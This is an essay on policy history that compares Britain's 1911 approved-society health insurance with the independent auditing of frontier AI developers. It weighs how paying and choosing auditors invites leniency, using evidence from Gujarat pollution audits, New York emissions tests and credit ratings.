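Suppose a man's society adds 2s a week to his sick pay, a rival adds 5s, and he is ill for two weeks a year. If he moves, he loses 4s a year for about four and a half years, or 18s in total. After that he gains 6s a year, so he needs another three years to make up the loss. By then at least one new valuation could have changed what both societies offered.

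The societies disagreed about whether the wait to transfer was a problem. The Ancient Order of Foresters, a large friendly society, told the Royal Commission that the wait was healthy and that nobody had to transfer. The industrial companies' societies saw no evidence of hardship. But the trade union societies said transfers had become "almost impossible", and dentists objected that a boy who had dental treatment at school could go without it for seven years after leaving at fourteen.

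The Commission decided the penalty was too severe and recommended cutting the wait to two years for people who transferred. It kept some delay because it feared societies would canvass each other's members, and because newcomers would draw on a surplus they had not helped to build. It also wanted the minister to be able to stop a society from accepting transfers if they increased its membership too quickly.

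Free movement could also ruin a weak society. A G predicted in 1913 that healthy members would desert any society with a deficit and push it further into insolvency. The Act already partly guarded against this by keeping a member who left before his old society had made good a deficit liable for his share of the levy or cut in benefits. This protected those who stayed, but it also stopped members of a badly run society from escaping the consequences by leaving.

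Some societies went further and agreed not to accept each other's members. The health minister, Kingsley Wood, confirmed this in May 1937 and said it was legal because a society could reject an applicant on any ground except age (Hansard, 1937). Parliament suspended transfers altogether in 1939 as a wartime measure. In February 1937 the MP James Griffiths had complained in Parliament that the gap in benefits was drawing members away from the poorer societies (Hansard, 1937). By October 1945 he was the minister responsible, and he declined to restore the right to transfer because of the extra work for the societies and his own staff (Hansard, 1945).

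### Workers whom no society insured

Societies could protect their surpluses by refusing applicants who were likely to fall ill. The Royal Commission's minority report, which argued for ending the societies' role, objected that this separated the healthy from the sick and failed those who most needed the scheme.

Anyone who did not join a society became a "deposit contributor", with an individual account at the Post Office. This was hardly insurance, because benefits stopped when the account was empty. A man who had paid in 7d a week for twenty-six weeks had at most 15s 2d in his account. Sick pay of ten shillings a week cost the account about 7s 9d after the state's share, so he could draw it for about two weeks, compared with twenty-six for a society member with the same record.

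Deposit contributors were a small class, which the Commission put at about 240,000 people, or 1.5 per cent of the insured. Most were not in poor health, although officials had expected them to be. In a Scottish sample described by the Commission, societies had refused only 8 per cent, and more than two-thirds had failed to join one through neglect or ignorance. An earlier survey of 898 deposit contributors, reported by A G, found only 20 who were there because of ill health. Many did not stay long. According to the Commission, 44,870 of them moved into societies in England in 1922.

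If the Scottish proportion held across Britain, societies had shut out about 19,000 people completely. That figure excludes people who had to settle for another society after their preferred one refused them, and nobody seems to have counted them. For those shut out by their health, the Commission proposed a separate mutual fund, with rejection by one or more societies as the test for admission.

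### Fifty members in a million

Members who could not easily leave a society could, on paper, still vote. The Royal Commission described member control as one of the main arguments for using approved societies, and the Act made it a condition of approval. But the Commission's majority found that members of some of the largest industrial companies' societies had no effective means of control, and that in many other societies the great majority ignored the means they had.

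According to the minority report, each of the two large Prudential societies had more than a million members and a quorum of 50, which included any officers and committee members present. The National Amalgamated, with over two million members, also needed 50 for a meeting in England. About 20 of these could be officers and committee men, so 30 ordinary members were enough. At the Liverpool Victoria, which had nearly half a million members, four were enough. Attendance could be poor in small societies too. The Mayfield Temperance Friendly Society, which had 48 members, failed to assemble its quorum of eight in 1922.

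The majority thought this apathy regrettable but natural, since shareholders and voters in county elections behaved in much the same way, and few people would give up an evening to discuss regulations or a stranger's claim for sick pay. The minority concluded that Parliament's intention had failed, and estimated that two-thirds of insured people probably had no real control over their societies.

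Members may have stayed away from meetings because they were content or because they saw no point in going. Either way, the officers of a large society had little to fear from a vote. They had slightly more to fear from members leaving, but the transfer rules made leaving expensive for the member.

### A customer who wants a favourable report

Despite these limits, a worker was choosing a society that acted on his behalf. He wanted prompt sick pay and good additional benefits, and a society that provided them was doing the job Parliament had given it. His interests conflicted with the scheme's aims mainly when he claimed, since he might then prefer a society that asked few questions. But such leniency reduced the surplus available to the other members, which gave the society's officers a reason to resist it.

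An AI developer chooses and pays the auditor that looks for its failings, and the developer gains from a report that is favourable, quick and cheap. It also has some reason to want a thorough audit, because it may want to learn about dangers it has missed and would suffer from a serious accident. But much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who have never dealt with the company and who do not choose the auditor, pay it or vote in its meetings. This makes the AI market harder to trust than the 1911 system, in which the insured worker was at least a customer of his society, though a badly informed one.

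AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that letting developers choose and pay their verifiers is a key design flaw in the current proposals for independent verification organizations, and recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. Anthropic (2026), a likely buyer of such services, warns in its *Advanced AI Framework* of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding and most lenient evaluator.

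The auditor's dependence on each client makes the conflict worse. An auditor with five clients, each paying $4 million a year, and annual costs of $18 million would make a profit of $2 million a year. If one client left, the auditor would lose 20 per cent of its income and run at a loss of $2 million a year until it cut its costs. An approved society with a million members would lose only a millionth of its membership if one left, so its officers could refuse an unjustified claim without worrying about losing that member.

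Suppose a critical report raises an auditor's chance of losing the client by *p*, and the auditor expects to earn *V* from that client. Suppose also that a false favourable report would be discovered with probability *q*, and that the auditor would then lose *L*. An auditor that cared only about money would report honestly if *qL* were greater than *pV*.

Suppose the contract would otherwise last five more years, so *V* is $20 million, and a critical report raises the risk of losing it by 30 percentage points. An honest critical report would then cost the auditor $6 million on average. If a false report has only a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $120 million, or six years of the auditor's entire income, to outweigh that loss. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, a penalty of just over $12 million is enough. If the developer has no say in who audits it, *p* falls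 towards zero and even a small penalty would deter a false report.

These figures are invented, and auditors have motives besides money. The balance also depends on the supply of qualified auditors. A developer that cannot find another has less power to threaten the one it has, so the present shortage may protect the best auditors for a while. The shortage protects them less under a law like Illinois's, which lets a developer hire an auditor who is not among the best.

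### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone changes these terms comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants had to have an environmental audit every year. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who needed accreditation from the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the usual system and moved the other 233 to a new one with four differences:

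- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit on particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Faulty equipment or carelessness can't easily explain this, because honest errors would have fallen on both sides of the limit.

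The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average across the pollutants measured, with most of the reductions coming from the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

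The experiment cannot show which change had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and re-examination together. Only the bonus for accuracy started later, so comparing the two years gives some idea of its effect. But the auditors may also have changed their behaviour in the second year because they had learned that the repeat visits were real. A regulator could introduce any of the four changes alone, but it could not promise the results that Gujarat got from all four together.

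Pollution auditing also differs from AI auditing in ways that probably made reform easier. A second team can remeasure the particulate matter in a chimney and compare it with a legal limit. An AI auditor often has to judge whether safeguards are adequate or whether evidence supports a company's conclusion, and two honest experts may disagree. Re-examination can still show that the first auditor ignored documents or ran a test badly, but it will less often prove that a report was false. The experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors favor those who pay them, but weaker evidence that the same reforms would fix the problem in AI.

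### Assigning auditors to developers

The most direct remedy is for a regulator to assign auditors, because a developer that does not choose its auditor cannot reward leniency with future work. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria fixed in advance, such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic's support is more persuasive because the plan would limit some of its own freedom. But its framework includes the plan only as an option, and otherwise has each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator.

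An agency that rated AI auditors would publicly favour some competitors over others, which Beveridge thought impossible for approved societies. Parliament had promised the societies equal treatment as they competed for members. AI auditors have no such promise yet, and legislators who want ratings should avoid making one.

In the 1920s the Royal Commission also considered distributing the deposit contributors among the approved societies, but rejected the plan as costly and contentious. There were nearly 50,000 new cases every six months, one person in bad health could damage the finances of a small society, and some societies, such as those for teetotallers, would not take members who did not share their principles. In the Irish Free State, which had inherited the 1911 scheme, the *National Health Insurance Act, 1929* (Irish Statute Book) required the Insurance Commissioners to transfer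 deposit contributors who had not joined a society in time to one that the Commissioners selected. In selecting it, they had to consider how well it was organised to serve the whole country. The Act also removed societies' general power to expel insured members.

Most of the British objections would not apply to AI audits. There are only a few large frontier developers to assign, and a difficult one need not hurt the auditor's finances if the fee covers the work. The main problem is that there may also be very few auditors. With two qualified firms, a developer has an even chance of getting the one it prefers, and each firm knows it will probably audit the same developer again. Random assignment also ignores expertise, so the regulator would have to draw from firms able to do the particular job and let a developer object for a specific reason, such as a conflict of interest.

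Anthropic also suggests letting the developer choose its evaluator, but allowing an agency to act against the developer if the evaluator proves unqualified or insufficiently independent, or has too little time or access. This needs less administration than assigning evaluators, and it makes an obviously weak choice risky. But it would do little to stop a developer from choosing the slightly more accommodating of two competent auditors.

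### Separating the fee from the client

Anthropic also proposes paying evaluators from government funding or a common industry fund, so that they do not depend financially on any one developer. The 1911 scheme shows why this may not be enough. Its central fund prevented employers from withholding money from societies they disliked, but a society still lost income when it lost members.

An AI audit fund would work the same way if developers still chose their auditors. Suppose each developer pays a levy and the fund pays $4 million to whichever auditor the developer selects. An auditor dropped for being strict would still lose the $4 million. Pooling would stop a developer from delaying payment or haggling over the fee during the audit, but auditors would still fear losing the client unless someone else selected them. Pooled funding should therefore be combined with assignment of auditors,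 as in Gujarat.

If the developers jointly controlled the fund, they might share an interest in undemanding audits. Government funding would avoid that, but auditors would be exposed to budget cuts and taxpayers would have to pay for inspecting very rich companies. A compulsory levy on developers seems better, with the rate fixed in law and a public body in charge of spending. It would resemble the stamps of 1912, except that those who pay would have no say in where the money goes.

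Rotation, which forces a developer to change auditors after a set number of years, limits how much any one client is worth to an auditor. In the last year of its term, an auditor has no renewal to protect. But the developer still chooses the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency would help an auditor win new clients. Each change also loses the outgoing auditor's knowledge of the developer, which matters when the deeper grades of audit described by Brundage and colleagues take months or years. Rotation would work better with long terms that the developer cannot cut short without the regulator's consent.

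The AI industry may be too small for a limit on the share of income an auditor can earn from a single client, although the arithmetic above makes such a limit look attractive. A specialist would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay within a 15 per cent limit, but only six companies promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor. A specialist that audited all six for equal fees would earn nearly 17 per cent of its income from each. The limit would favour large accountancy firms with plenty of other business over the small groups that know the most about frontier models. Grants or public contracts could help a specialist stay under the limit, but these would amount to pooled funding.

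Disclosure is the easiest remedy to introduce. Anthropic would have evaluators certify their independence. The certification could cover their funding and pay, any shares they own in developers, and their staff's board seats and employment. Anthropic also suggests cooling-off periods before an evaluator's staff can take a job with a developer, much like the rule that California's legislators dropped. Evaluators would generally be free to publish concerns about a developer's conduct during a review, provided they protect confidential information.

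Better information could have helped a worker in 1912 choose a better society. The public does not choose AI auditors, so disclosing an auditor's terms works only if a regulator, court, investor or customer acts on the information. The reason a developer ended an auditor's contract might be the most useful item to disclose, and it is missing from Anthropic's list. A rule requiring the developer and the auditor to explain the termination separately to the regulator would make it harder for a developer to drop a strict auditor quietly.

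### Licences and reputations at stake

Defenders of private verification accept that developers will pay, but argue that other forces will keep auditors honest. AI Frontiers opposes the arrangement but sets out their case that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, that competition pushes them to improve their standards, and that the government that licenses them can hold them to account. Business groups opposing AB 1405 made a related argument in a letter quoted by the California Assembly's privacy committee. They asked for certified professionals who would face reputational and legal consequences for misconduct, and described the existing field of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent".

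The calculation above gives the defenders some support. If an auditor loses its licence over a false report, it loses all five clients, whose contracts are worth $100 million over five years. Honesty with one client costs it $6 million on average. An auditor motivated only by money would therefore report honestly as long as the chance of discovery was above 6 per cent. So the threat of losing a licence can be a powerful restraint even if regulators catch only a small share of bad audits.

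Reputation can restrain auditors too, if the people who care about it value rigour. When METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report, a bland review would have damaged its reputation among researchers. But a company that only needs a signature to satisfy the law may prefer an auditor known for being easy to work with. Reputation helps most when someone other than the developer relies on the report and can tell a good audit from a bad one.

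The Gujarat case is evidence that licensing auditors is not enough. Auditors there already needed the regulator's accreditation, yet they reported that most of the offending plants complied. The threat of losing a licence does little to deter false reports if nobody repeats the measurements, or if auditors doubt that the regulator would act on what it found.

That doubt may be reasonable for AI. If only two organisations can assess the largest developers, revoking one licence would leave those developers with a single assessor. The assessors would know that a regulator would hesitate to do that over anything short of fraud.

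## What intermediaries compete on

In November 1911 an MP named Fell asked Lloyd George whether the many societies expected to start work under the insurance bill could advertise and compete for business. Lloyd George replied that preventing competition was impossible "and indeed undesirable", but that the Insurance Commissioners could limit its expense by fixing a maximum for administration costs (Hansard, 1911). When Fell asked whether the societies would be ordinary commercial institutions, Lloyd George said no, because they could not profit from anything in the bill.

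His answer addressed the cost of competition but not what the societies would compete on. Contributions were uniform and the Act fixed ordinary sick pay, so the societies could compete only on additional benefits, service and salesmanship. AI auditors will have more to compete on, because none of the American laws of 2026 fixes their fees. Some of what they could offer a developer would defeat the purpose of the audit.

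Approved societies were non-profit and their administration costs were capped, but the people who ran them could still make money from them. The Royal Commission on National Health Insurance wished some societies had thought more about their members when spending money on administration "within the prescribed limit". Some societies paid a parent body to do the state insurance work, which the Commission would have allowed only if members gained a substantial advantage from it. It wanted to ban arrangements in which a society paid most of its administration money to its own secretary, who contracted to do all the work.

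### From low sickness to additional benefits

If a society's members drew less sick pay than the actuaries had allowed for, the difference appeared as a surplus at the next valuation. The society kept part of it in reserve and could spend the rest on additional benefits.

Suppose two societies have 10,000 men each. Members of the first draw sick pay for an average of one week a year, and members of the second for a week and a half. At 10s a week, the first society pays out £5,000 a year and the second £7,500. The difference is £2,500 a year, or 5s a member. Over the five years between valuations it comes to £12,500, before interest.

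Leaving aside reserves and the state's share of the cost, the first society could use that £2,500 to raise its sick pay from 10s a week to 15s, because it has only 10,000 weeks of sickness to pay for. In the second society, with 15,000 weeks, the same sum would add only 3s 4d. Healthy members therefore helped a society both by producing the surplus and by leaving fewer weeks of sickness to spend it on.

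Beveridge put the yearly allocation for additional benefits, those beyond the statutory ones, at £5.85 million by 1938, when the scheme spent about £35 million on benefits of all kinds. Cash benefits took £2.2 million of the allocation, and the rest paid for treatment, mostly of teeth and eyes. The societies that offered additional benefits had 88 per cent of insured men and 81 per cent of insured women as members.

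Extra sick pay was less common, especially for women. Societies that offered it covered 63 per cent of insured men, 28 per cent of single and widowed women and 20 per cent of married women. The extra pay averaged 3.2s a week for men and 2.2s for women. A few hundred people got an extra 15s, but fewer than 3 per cent of men got more than 5s. The first society in the example would therefore have been near the top of the range.

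By then most societies no longer wanted to compete in this way. Organisations representing more than 90 per cent of members told Beveridge that societies should lose the power to add to sickness and disablement benefits.

### Good management or healthy members

The calculation above does not show why the first society had less sickness. Its members might have been younger or had safer jobs. Its officers might have been good at spotting false claims, or they might have turned away people who were really ill. The valuation would have produced the same surplus in every case.

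Witnesses before the Royal Commission disagreed about which explanation mattered most, though many credited careful administration, above all the supervision of claims. The Commission's majority agreed that this helped but thought the mix of members mattered much more. It observed that a society of rural workers was almost certain to do better than one of chemical workers. Even if every society had been equally well run, the differences between them would have been almost as great. Strictness did not guarantee good results, and some societies prospered without it.

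The stakes for members were high. In the results the majority examined, 1,880,630 insured people had no share in any surplus. More than a third of that number were entitled to the full five units on the Commission's scale, five times the lowest award.

The Royal Commission's minority report agreed about the facts, calling the effect of good management on valuation results "grossly exaggerated", but disagreed about what followed. The Commission's majority wanted societies to keep responsibility for their own finances, because nobody could reasonably expect "a high standard of efficiency and vigilance" without it. The minority replied that nobody could measure that standard, since an auditor could discover a payment that a society should not have made, but not one that it had wrongly refused to make. The minority feared that financial responsibility, if it worked as an incentive at all, would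 make societies stringent.

The majority's position is more coherent than it looks. If financial responsibility made every society careful, the remaining differences between them would come mostly from their members, and management would seem unimportant even though the incentive was working. But some lax societies prospered, which suggests that the incentive was weak where members were healthy. The minority's objection holds either way, because a society could gain from a wrongful refusal that no auditor would find.

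The minority also noticed that a large surplus had kept the disparities between societies from getting the attention they deserved, because nearly every society could pay the normal rate of benefit or more. The surplus was £40 million to £45 million across the whole scheme, and the minority was sure Parliament could not have foreseen it. With heavier claims or a tighter actuarial estimate, societies would have differed just as much, but many would have been unable to pay even the normal benefits, and Parliament would have had to step in.

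### Selling life insurance to the same member

Competition also rewarded success in selling life insurance. In June 1911, Lloyd George said that the industrial assurance companies dealt almost entirely in life insurance and could not help to run the scheme as they were, but that the government would welcome them if they created self-governing organisations to do the work (Hansard, 1911). The companies created these organisations and brought their door-to-door agents with them.

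A worker who joined an approved society through an insurance company's agent was a likely customer for one of the company's own policies. Beveridge concluded that the companies' service to health insurance was directly associated with "securing customers for industrial assurance" and had greatly helped them extend their business. The companies' approved societies made no profit and perhaps even a loss, but he thought the profit motive of the companies or their agents in effect governed the societies.

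The companies did help the scheme, because they had an organisation ready to enrol millions of people who had never belonged to a friendly society. Beveridge also accepted that running two kinds of insurance together might cost less than running them separately. But he objected to any future arrangement in which the companies would pay sickness benefit entirely at the state's risk, because they would then have a reason to be generous with public money to win life insurance customers. Under the 1911 scheme, generosity with sick pay at least reduced the society's own surplus. An AI auditor that wants to sell a developer other services has no such restraint, because it loses nothing by writing a lenient report unless someone finds out.

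The figures in Beveridge's report give these shares of approved society membership:

| Type of society | 1912 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to industrial assurance companies | 41.5% | 46.6% |
| Friendly societies without branches | 22.8% | 28.3% |
| Friendly societies with branches | 23.7% | 16.5% |
| Trade unions | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| Employers' provident funds | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The companies' societies grew from nearly 42 per cent of members to nearly 47 per cent, and centrally run friendly societies gained even more. Branch-based friendly societies and trade unions together fell from about 35 per cent to under 25 per cent. The trend is clear, although the early statistics were imperfect and the later ones include Northern Ireland.

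Salesmanship is only part of the explanation. A worker who moved to another town could count on personal attention only from a large society with agents everywhere, so some people may have had good reason to choose a large one. The companies' share of insured women also fell, from 59 per cent to just under 55 per cent, although they had the same sales force. The figures show that the market was not moving towards the small societies where members had the most real control, but not how many people joined a society for its additional benefits.

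Competition also led to hundreds of societies operating in Liverpool and Glasgow. In Reading, a smaller town, the number rose from 245 in the 1920s to 361 in 1942. Of the 219 societies with members in Dundee, 61 had one member there and 54 had between two and nine. Each needed a way to pay those members when they were ill. Across the country, about 6,600 societies and branches still required separate valuations. AI auditing has too few organisations for this kind of waste, and a second auditor at the same developer might be worth its cost as a check on the first.

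### What a developer can compare

Unlike a worker choosing a society in 1912, a frontier developer knows its own models and can judge whether an auditor is asking good questions. Auditors will therefore learn quickly what their clients reward, which is good only if the clients want rigour.

Price competition can make audits more efficient or less thorough. Suppose a thorough audit takes 10,000 hours at $300 an hour, or $3 million. One rival offers to do it for $2.1 million because better software lets it run the same tests in 7,000 hours. Another offers the same price but leaves out 3,000 hours of tests. A member of the public who sees two favourable summaries cannot tell which auditor left out tests, though the developer probably can.

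Auditors can also compete on speed, because each week that a finished model waits for release costs the developer revenue. An auditor can save time by automating its tests or by accepting the developer's own results without repeating them.

An auditor can also be lenient without lying. The Illinois law requires auditors to explain any "material" departure from the rules on safety frameworks, which leaves them some room to decide what is material. They can also choose a cautious verb in the summary, or give the developer the benefit of the doubt when a document is missing. Two auditors could both defend their choices and still differ in how often they find fault.

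Consulting is the closest parallel to the life policies of 1912. In the earlier calculation, an auditor with a $20 million contract at stake lost $6 million on average by being honest. If the client also buys $6 million of consulting a year for the same five years, the auditor has $50 million at stake and loses $15 million on average by being honest. It might sell the audit at a loss to win the consulting work.

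The independence rules in the 2026 laws only partly address this. Under California's AB 1405, someone will have to decide how much consulting on other matters is too much, and the Illinois ban on financial interests may not cover an ordinary contract for advice. A plain ban on selling other services to an audit client would be easier to enforce, but it would make auditing less attractive to large consultancies while qualified auditors are scarce.

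### Emissions tests in New York

Car owners in New York State choose who tests their vehicles' emissions, and most testers are private garages that want to keep their customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used this market to study whether competition makes inspectors lenient, drawing on about 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed stations from 2007 to 2010.

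The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by charging less. They earned far more from repairs and servicing, which could cost an owner over $2,200 a year on one popular model. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

The researchers counted the other stations within 0.2 miles of each one, about two city blocks. Each additional station raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after they allowed for mileage, neighbourhood, year, and the car's age, make and model. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so one more competitor meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates continued to rise until a station had five or six competitors.

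Stations in busy areas might have tested better cars or made better repairs, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. They found that competition did not, on average, make stations more lenient if they tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars or a university's vans, and so had no customers to lose. Competition also had little effect on how leniently stations tested luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

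The most persuasive evidence comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer before a test, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which take some driving to become ready again. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two indicators unset, while newer cars could have only one, so it was easier to pass older cars this way. Each additional neighbouring test station raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer cars. It is hard to think of an honest reason for the effect to stop at the 2001 model year.

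New stations reacted about four times as strongly to each neighbour as established ones did. When they had no neighbours, new stations were stricter than established ones, so they do not seem to have been dishonest by nature. But they had few regular customers and could not offer a lower price. Regulators who hope that new AI auditors will raise standards face a similar risk, because a newcomer badly needs its first clients and leniency may be the easiest thing for it to offer.

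In 2010, New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still affected the stations' results, although it might have done more damage without those checks.

Paying AI auditors from a common fund while developers still choose them carries a further risk, as New York's fixed price suggests. If every auditor earned the same fee, they could not compete on price and would have more reason to compete on leniency.

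### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Credit rating agencies are more like AI auditors than garages are. There are few agencies, they assess large companies that usually pay them, and years can pass before anyone learns whether a judgement was right. A garage, by contrast, has thousands of customers and little reputation to lose outside its neighbourhood.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because its share grew faster in some industries than in others, they could compare how the two older agencies behaved under more and less competition between 1995 and 2006.

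They found that as Fitch's market share grew, the older agencies gave higher ratings. Those ratings became less closely related to bond yields, the returns that investors demanded for the risk, and worse at predicting which companies would fail to repay their debts.

The rise in ratings was modest. A typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation, or about 14 percentage points) went with a one-step upgrade for roughly one company in five. The figure was about one in nine in an analysis that followed the same companies over time and adjusted for changes in their finances.

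The loss of accuracy looks more serious. Where Fitch's share was low, companies rated "speculative" (riskier) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment grade" (safer). Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These figures come from a version of the analysis that used only Standard & Poor's ratings.

Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. A strict agency gives up some income now in return for future business from people who trust its ratings. If competitors will take much of that business anyway, a good reputation is worth less. Companies shopping for the best rating are a less likely cause, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated essentially all American corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer paid.

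However, Fitch did not expand into industries at random, and whatever attracted it might also have affected ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the evidence with the same problem in mind, so the causal claim is open to dispute. The New York study has the stronger design because its fleet stations and model-year rule provide comparisons that the ratings data lack.

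Other evidence is mixed. A study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. It also found that pressure from regulators made agencies less likely to inflate ratings to win business.

Competition has sometimes improved assessments. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market, and a study that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. But investors who use the analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, and the forecasts soon prove right or wrong. An AI auditor usually has no such customers and gets slower feedback.

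### The case for regulatory markets

Supporters of competing AI auditors know the danger of leniency. They propose to let private bodies compete while the state decides what those bodies must achieve. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest account. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

In their model, a government licenses several private regulators and requires AI companies to hire one. The government sets outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators work out how to achieve them. A company may switch, but only to another licensed regulator. Because every licensed regulator has to achieve these outcomes, they are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how strictly they protect the public.

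The argument for competition is that it encourages invention. Hadfield and Clark think governments cannot write detailed technical rules quickly enough and are poor at developing new technology. AI companies can do both, but nobody elected them to decide which risks the public should bear. In a market for oversight, the elected government would still choose the goals, but investors would have a reason to fund better testing tools, and engineers would have a reason to leave AI companies to build those tools.

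One of their examples is a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would license testing firms whose work "warrants high confidence" that the model can withstand state-of-the-art attempts to misuse it. An expert group would decide what counts as state of the art and keep revising its judgement. If one firm discovers a better way to attack a model, the expert group can make every other firm defend against it. This raises the minimum standard, which answers the objection that auditors who do not compete on quality will do only the minimum.

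*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813. A developer certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused its models. Ball wants several such bodies to compete so that they hold down the cost and complexity of compliance, test different methods and serve different parts of the industry, such as open models or robotics.

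His safeguard against leniency is collective punishment. If an auditor negligently overlooks one client's failings, the government can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their legal protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid an auditor known to be lax. But this depends on developers knowing how an auditor treats their competitors, and much of an auditor's work is confidential. Collective punishment also makes revocation politically harder. If two auditors divide the industry equally, punishing one removes protection from half the industry, including developers that did nothing wrong.

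In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Freedman, also argue for competition. They want several independent verification organisations (IVOs) to compete for licences to verify each kind of safety claim. The IVOs would design and run the tests, and the state could revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and large customers could insist on verification, so developers would have a reason to care whether outsiders trusted their auditor.

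Hadfield and Freedman support the idea with examples such as FINRA, a private body that oversees American brokerage firms under a government regulator, and ICANN, which manages internet names. These show that private bodies can do public work under supervision. But they are weak evidence for competition, because each is the only body doing its task, and the firms it oversees cannot switch to a rival.

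### When competition could improve the methods

The theory depends on the state being able to tell whether an auditor achieves the required outcome. This may be possible for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count. It is much harder for catastrophes. Suppose one auditor's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, the first auditor has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the second has an 82 per cent chance, so their records would probably look identical.

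Even with enough incidents to count, the state would have to separate the effect of an auditor's work from the riskiness of its clients. An auditor could get a good record by accepting only cautious developers, just as a society of rural workers could build up a surplus without being well managed. If licences depended on raw incident rates, auditors would avoid the developers that most needed inspection. The surpluses of 1926 are a good reason to doubt any league table that does not adjust for differences between clients.

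Officials could measure auditors better by testing them directly. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could stress-test a private regulator's procedures, for example by trying to break into systems it had approved. For frontier AI, officials could hide known faults in a test model and count how many each auditor found. They could give every auditor the same model, so that differences between clients would not affect the results. The tests would have to change often, because auditors might learn to look for the kinds of fault officials usually plant. Officials would also learn little from a staged exercise about how an auditor treats a paying client. But they would learn which methods worked best, and auditors would have a reason to improve their methods.

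Competition among regulators also requires enough companies to regulate. Hadfield and Clark warn that it will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, since each regulator must have several clients and face a real risk of losing them. They imagine a government supervising five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. For frontier models, this arrangement would spare the government almost no work. The six companies that promised the White House an audit could give three auditors two clients each, or two auditors three each. To supervise those auditors properly, an agency would need much of the expertise required to inspect the developers itself. Licensing the same auditors in many countries would not help much, because the largest developers would still be the same few companies.

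The state must also closely supervise the auditors it licenses. Hadfield and Clark cite credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis and the safety approval of Boeing's 737 MAX as cases in which governments relied on others to do the checking and supervised them too little. They accept that their model still needs well-funded public oversight and technical experts in government. This limits the argument that private auditors can make up for a weak state, because a state that cannot judge AI developers may also struggle to judge their auditors.

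What auditors compete on depends on who chooses them. If developers choose, a test that finds more faults may lose an auditor clients, unless the licence requires its competitors to use the test too. If an agency rated auditors on how well they found planted faults and assigned the best ones to developers, the same test would bring an auditor more work. This would keep the incentive to invent better tests, which is the strongest part of Hadfield and Clark's case, but developers would lose the freedom to choose and switch auditors that Hadfield and Clark propose.

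## Checking the certificates: sickness claims and safety audits

An approved society gave its members sick pay but relied on their doctors to certify that they were ill. The doctor resembles an AI auditor more closely than the society does, because he vouched for something the society could not easily check, and the patient he reported on had chosen him.

### The panel doctor's signature

"Panel doctors" treated insured workers and took their name from the list, or panel, that each Insurance Committee kept. They earned a fixed yearly fee for each insured patient, however often the patient came. *GPs and the Politics of Health Insurance in Britain, c.1900 to 1939* (Locke, 2020) gives the fee as 9s from 1924. The fee came through the committee, not the approved society. The Royal Commission on National Health Insurance called the contract between committees and "individual independent doctors"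 the scheme's "cardinal principle".

The society paid out on every certificate but had no contract with the doctor who signed it. The doctor lost nothing by signing, but he might lose the patient if he refused. One patient's fee alone gave him little reason to sign, because a doctor with 1,000 insured patients earned £450 a year from them and lost only 0.1 per cent of that when one left. The AI auditor in the earlier example lost 20 per cent of its income with one client. But panel doctors also treated insured workers' families privately, so a doctor who offended a patient could lose those fees too.

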